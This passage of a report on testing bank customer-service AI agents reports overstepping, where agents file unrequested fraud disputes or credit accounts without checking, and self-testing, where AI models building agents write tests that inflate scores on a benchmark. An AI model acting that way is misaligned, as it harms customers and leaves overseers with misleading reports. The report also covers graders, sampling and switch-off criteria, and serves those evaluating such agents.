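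The 94% of banking conversations that failed did not necessarily all break the law, because one missed step is enough to fail and some steps come from a firm's workflow. One insurance rule, for example, requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rules, and stronger models have come out since. But the AI grader seems to have been lenient. An expert who marked 120 of the conversations agreed with 83 of the grader's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes. Yu and colleagues had used the same conversations to tune the grader, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

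A bank can use ordinary software instead of the model for some of these steps. In CXBench, software outside the model submitted each dispute only after the customer had confirmed the details, so the agent couldn't skip that step. Ordinary code could also send the notice about written confirmation every time a case opens. The bank could then test that code instead of thousands of conversations in which the model might omit the notice.

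### A fictional bank with 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether agents can cope with rules scattered over hundreds of documents, as they are at real banks. It uses an invented bank, Rho-Bank, whose 698 documents cover 21 kinds of product as well as internal procedures. Some of the agent's tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to find the right page before it can, for example, close an account. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions each.

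An agent passes a task only if Rho-Bank's database ends up exactly as it should. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a payment and to raise her credit limit. The bank refuses limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles her requests in that order will fail.

At publication the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was 39.7% even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed. Results have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the test, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which covers the same banking tasks, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The set-ups may differ, so these scores aren't strictly comparable.

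Shi and colleagues made the tasks hard on purpose, and most customers ask simpler things, so the 51% score does not estimate how often a bank's chatbot would fail. The kinds of failure are more useful to a bank than the score. In one task, a customer whose dispute is still under review says the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credited her account without checking. Sierra found agents that completed the task and then did something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when asked only for a replacement card. At a real US bank, that extra dispute could start an investigation with legal deadlines.

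### Transfer at the fourth request

Under Rho-Bank's instructions, when a customer asks for a person about something the agent can handle, the agent should tell her that it can help and try to do so. If she asks four times, it may transfer her. Other documents can override this rule for particular situations.

An agent that transfers a customer to a human at her first request will usually leave her task unfinished in the database and so probably fail the test, while one that puts her off three times and finishes the job will pass. For a firm with handover duties, a high score on such tests partly reflects behaviour the firm should forbid. Where the EU right to human intervention applies, a customer doesn't have to ask four times, and in the UK three refusals could well be an unreasonable barrier under the Consumer Duty.

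The score still shows that an agent can find a written policy and follow it, and an agent that follows a bad handover rule would probably follow a better one. A firm that wants to use the test should therefore rewrite the rule, change the expected outcomes so that a transfer at the first request counts as a pass, and rerun the test. If a supplier quotes a τ-Knowledge score, the firm should ask which handover rule the agent was following.

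### The same case with a different customer

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated customers. Its 132 customer-service cases cover matters such as orders and memberships, and none are from banking. The agent must escalate to a manager in 34 cases and approve or refuse a request according to a rule in 71. The other 27 involve an identity check, a customer who misremembers a fact, or a customer who may keep pushing.

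Scores ranged from 23% to 94%, but the overall score is a poor measure of handovers. An agent that never escalated anything could still score up to 74% by getting the 98 cases that didn't need a handover right. A firm should therefore count separately how many of the 34 cases that needed a handover the agent passed on, and how many of the 98 it passed on needlessly. In one case, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but then sent her to a manager, although the policy told them to close the case. At a bank, a missed transfer can do far more harm than a needless one, so a test that gives both errors the same weight can favour the wrong agent.

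The customer's manner also affected the results. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of the cases when the customer doubted herself and 72.0% of the same cases when the customer asked for the reason behind each decision. That is one of the largest gaps Deng and colleagues found, but the pattern is general. Across the 14 models with full records, completion averaged about 7 percentage points lower than with a neutral customer, whether customers wanted reasons or gave up easily after a refusal. A bank that tests its chatbot with patient colleagues who know how banking works will overestimate how well it performs.

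### How many trials are enough

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If eight customers report unauthorised payments one morning, the agent will more likely than not mishandle at least one report. The same calculation applies to a conversation with eight steps. To get all eight steps right 95% of the time, the agent must get each one right 99.4% of the time.

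The sum assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real agents. In one set-up of τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.2 passed 24.7% of the tasks on a single try and 13.4% on all four of its tries. If every task had had a 24.7% chance of success, it would have passed only 0.4% of them on all four tries. So it got some tasks right nearly every time and others almost never. This helps a bank, because it can find the kinds of request that usually fail and send them to staff, and the agent will be much more reliable on the rest.

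A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of completing 3,000 test conversations without a failure. If a test of that size finds no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large test with no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

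Suppose a bank receives 1,000 error notices a month and wants an AI agent to handle them. The last column shows how many the agent might mishandle each month, given its test result.

| Trials | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Mishandled notices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2 or 3 |

The bank should decide how many mistakes it can accept before it runs the test. If the limit is two mishandled notices a month, 300 trials without a failure are too few to justify a launch, but 3,000 are enough. If staff take four minutes to read each trial, reading 3,000 takes 200 hours and costs $9,000 at $45 an hour. At the $225 per missed notice assumed earlier, a 1% failure rate would cost $2,250 a month, so a larger test that caught this rate would pay for itself in four months.

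Now suppose the agent recognises all 3,000 notices but tells the customer about written confirmation in only 90% of the cases that need it. It passes on recognition but clearly fails the legal step, because one in ten of those customers would not hear about the requirement. The bank can launch the agent for recognition and have code or a clerk tell customers about written confirmation. The bank could not see this option from a single score for the whole agent.

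The 3,000 trials have to be different conversations. If the bank writes 100 scripts and runs each 30 times, failures will probably cluster in certain scripts, so the result is not much stronger evidence than 100 trials, and 100 trials without a failure support only a failure rate below 3%. The bank must also complete the 3,000 trials without a failure after its last change to the agent. A team that finds a failure, corrects the prompt and reruns the same tests has shown only that the agent can now pass those tests.

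### Who writes the tests

People who build a chatbot tend to write tests that it passes, and so do AI systems. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had AI models build agents for business tasks, including Rho-Bank's, and improve them using tests the models wrote. In 86 of 132 attempts, the new agent came close to a perfect score on its builder's test. Half of the attempts used no more than seven or eight test cases. Scores on hidden tests were much lower. During improvement, agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on the hidden ones.

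A bank can have staff who didn't build its chatbot test it, and let them keep part of the test secret from those who did. The best test material is what customers have already written, such as old error notices and complaints, with the names removed.

Simulated customers make it practical to run many trials. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests the agent that handles its customers' cards. Software simulates customers who talk to the agent, and returns made-up results when the agent tries to use the bank's systems. Before each round, the team writes down which result would count as an improvement. Versions that pass go to a live comparison, in which some customers get the old agent and some get the new one.

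The bank tested four versions of an earlier agent in simulated and real conversations and found that their simulated and real scores were closely related. But four versions is a small sample, and two of the study's contributors work for the company that makes the simulator. The method also can't reveal failures in the bank's real systems, because the agent never uses them in the simulation.

The live results are better evidence. The newer agent scored 36.7 points higher than the older one on a customer satisfaction measure that runs from −100 to 100, so probably few customers felt trapped. However, the bank's other main measure was the share of customers who finished without asking for a person, which is close to a containment rate, and the simulated tests of the newer agent checked for unnecessary transfers. A bank that copies this method should also test for cases where the agent should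 have transferred a customer but didn't.

### Live trials and the supervisors

Since 2025, firms have been able to test AI systems on real services with the FCA's involvement through its AI Live Testing scheme. PwC reported in December 2025 that participants were testing AI for complaints handling, spending and saving decisions, financial advice and debt, and that a second group would start soon. A wrong answer in any of these areas can cost the customer a lot. Participating firms can find out what the FCA asks about their evidence before a full launch. But taking part does not certify a system, and a firm would be unwise to assume that the Consumer Duty protects customers any less during a trial.

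In the United States, the nearest thing to a testing standard for banks has been the supervisors' guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. In 2011 the supervisors told banks to have people independent of a model's builders check it before use, and to keep comparing its results with what actually happened. They revised the guidance in 2026, but the revision probably doesn't cover chatbots built on language models, since Pape reports that the agencies have been putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and the OCC plans to ask the public about generative AI and AI agents.

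A bank gains little if the guidance doesn't cover its chatbot, because the rules on deception and error notices apply anyway. Independent checking is still a good habit, though the old methods only partly work for chatbots. A bank can compare a credit score's predictions with later defaults, but it has no such record for checking a chatbot's explanation of overdraft fees, so somebody has to read the conversations.

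### Reading conversations after launch

Customers will ask things that no tester thought of, so a bank needs to check a random sample of real conversations to learn how often its chatbot is wrong. It should also read extra conversations on risky subjects, such as disputes and early repayment, but leave them out of the error rate, because they would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

Small samples are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose a bank reads 200 random conversations a week, which takes 13 hours, and 2% normally contain an error. It expects four errors a week, but chance alone will produce eight or more in about one week in 20. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the bank will find eight or more in only slightly over half of the weeks. If it read 1,000 conversations a week and set an alarm at 29 errors, it would detect the doubling about 97% of the time and have a false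 alarm about one week in 30. The reading would cost $3,000 a week instead of $600.

Firms want an AI grader to read every conversation, but the grader needs checking too. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI graders with people on 5,000 labelled replies at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The grader was right 91.7% of the time about whether a reply created a business risk, such as promising too much, and 82.6% of the time about whether it contained invented or unsupported content. These percentages depend heavily on how common errors are. If 2% of a bank's conversations contain an error, a grader that approved everything would be right 98% of the time without catching a single error.

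A bank learns more by checking the conversations its AI grader flags separately from those it approves. Suppose the grader flags 300 of 10,000 conversations. Staff read all 300 and find that 180 contain errors. They also read 500 of the approved conversations and find errors in five, or 1%, which implies about 97 errors among all 9,700 approved. The estimated total is 277 errors, or 2.8%, which is close to the grader's 3% even though the grader missed about a third of the errors and wrongly flagged 120 good conversations. Because the estimate for approved conversations rests on only five errors, the true number there could be anywhere from about 30 to 225. If the missed errors have something in common, such as percentages that look plausible, the bank can have staff review conversations of that kind again.

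### When the supplier changes the model

A new version of a model can score higher overall and still be worse at something that matters. Suppose the old version passes 960 of a bank's 1,000 test conversations and the new one passes 970. The new version may have fixed 35 of the old failures and introduced 25 new ones. If several of the 25 involve error notices, the bank shouldn't switch, or should switch only for other subjects. The bank can identify the new failures only if it runs both versions on the same conversations and reads those where the results differ.

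The AI grader should stay the same during the comparison. When Yu and colleagues had a newer model grade the same recorded conversations, GLM-5.1's score on both results and steps rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. A bank that upgraded its chatbot and its grader together might mistake a higher score for an improvement in the chatbot.

When Nubank changed its agent's model, Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the best one against the existing agent with real customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and there was no statistically significant change in satisfaction. A missing legal notice might not affect satisfaction, however, because customers seldom know they should have received one, so the bank would have to test for missing notices separately.

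### Comparing outcomes for vulnerable customers

PwC recommends a dashboard that shows accuracy, complaints and customer outcomes by customer group. It also recommends testing with simulated customers who represent vulnerable people. A random sample of conversations usually includes too few vulnerable customers for the dashboard to compare groups reliably. If 5% of a bank's customers have a recorded vulnerability, 1,000 random conversations will include about 50 of them. Suppose the chatbot leaves 10 of those 50 without an answer, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true share for vulnerable customers could be between 11% and 33%, so they could be going unanswered slightly more often than other customers or three times as often. If the share were still 20% after reading 400 conversations from each group, the range would narrow to between 16% and 24%, which would be clear evidence of a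 gap.

The group of customers recorded as vulnerable is also incomplete, so the bank can add people whose messages mention events such as a death or loss of work, and people who asked for a human and then left the chat. Simulated customers help with testing before launch, but those in PersonaChatBench vary in manner, not in circumstances. A language model playing a bereaved customer may also explain its situation much more clearly than a bereaved person would. Charities that work with vulnerable people could supply more realistic messages.

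### When to switch it off

A bank should write down in advance what would make it switch off its chatbot, because when problems appear, staff may dismiss them as the result of an unusual week. The numbers below are illustrative and refer to the bank in the earlier examples.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent has moved money without the customer's agreement, even once | Remove that power everywhere within the hour |
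| Two customers got the same wrong figure for a charge | Replace the answers on that subject with fixed text, then search for other customers |
| Eight or more errors in the weekly sample of 200 | Read 800 more within two days, and restrict the chatbot if the rate is still at 4% |
| More than two mishandled error notices in a month | Send every message about a disputed payment to staff |
| The supplier has changed the model without notice | Return to the old version, or close the risky subjects until the new one passes |

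Most of these responses switch off one subject or action, not the whole chatbot. If a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a day stopped completely, the bank would need 250 clerks to answer them all, on the staffing assumptions used earlier, and it may have 38. Some customers would wait until another day, but a customer can't wait while a thief is using their card. The bank therefore needs a separate way for customers to report fraud when the chatbot is off.

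Going back to an older scripted chatbot has a drawback, since the scripted chatbot in the comparison by Stoianov and colleagues made errors far more often than the generative one. If a new model starts getting early-repayment charges wrong, a bank will probably harm fewer customers by stopping it from answering questions on that subject only than by moving everyone back to the scripted chatbot.

Somebody has to have the authority to switch the chatbot off at night and at weekends without calling a meeting, and should practise doing it. A rehearsal may show that the switch doesn't stop the voice agent, which runs on a different system, or that the website still displays "ask our assistant" after the chatbot is off.
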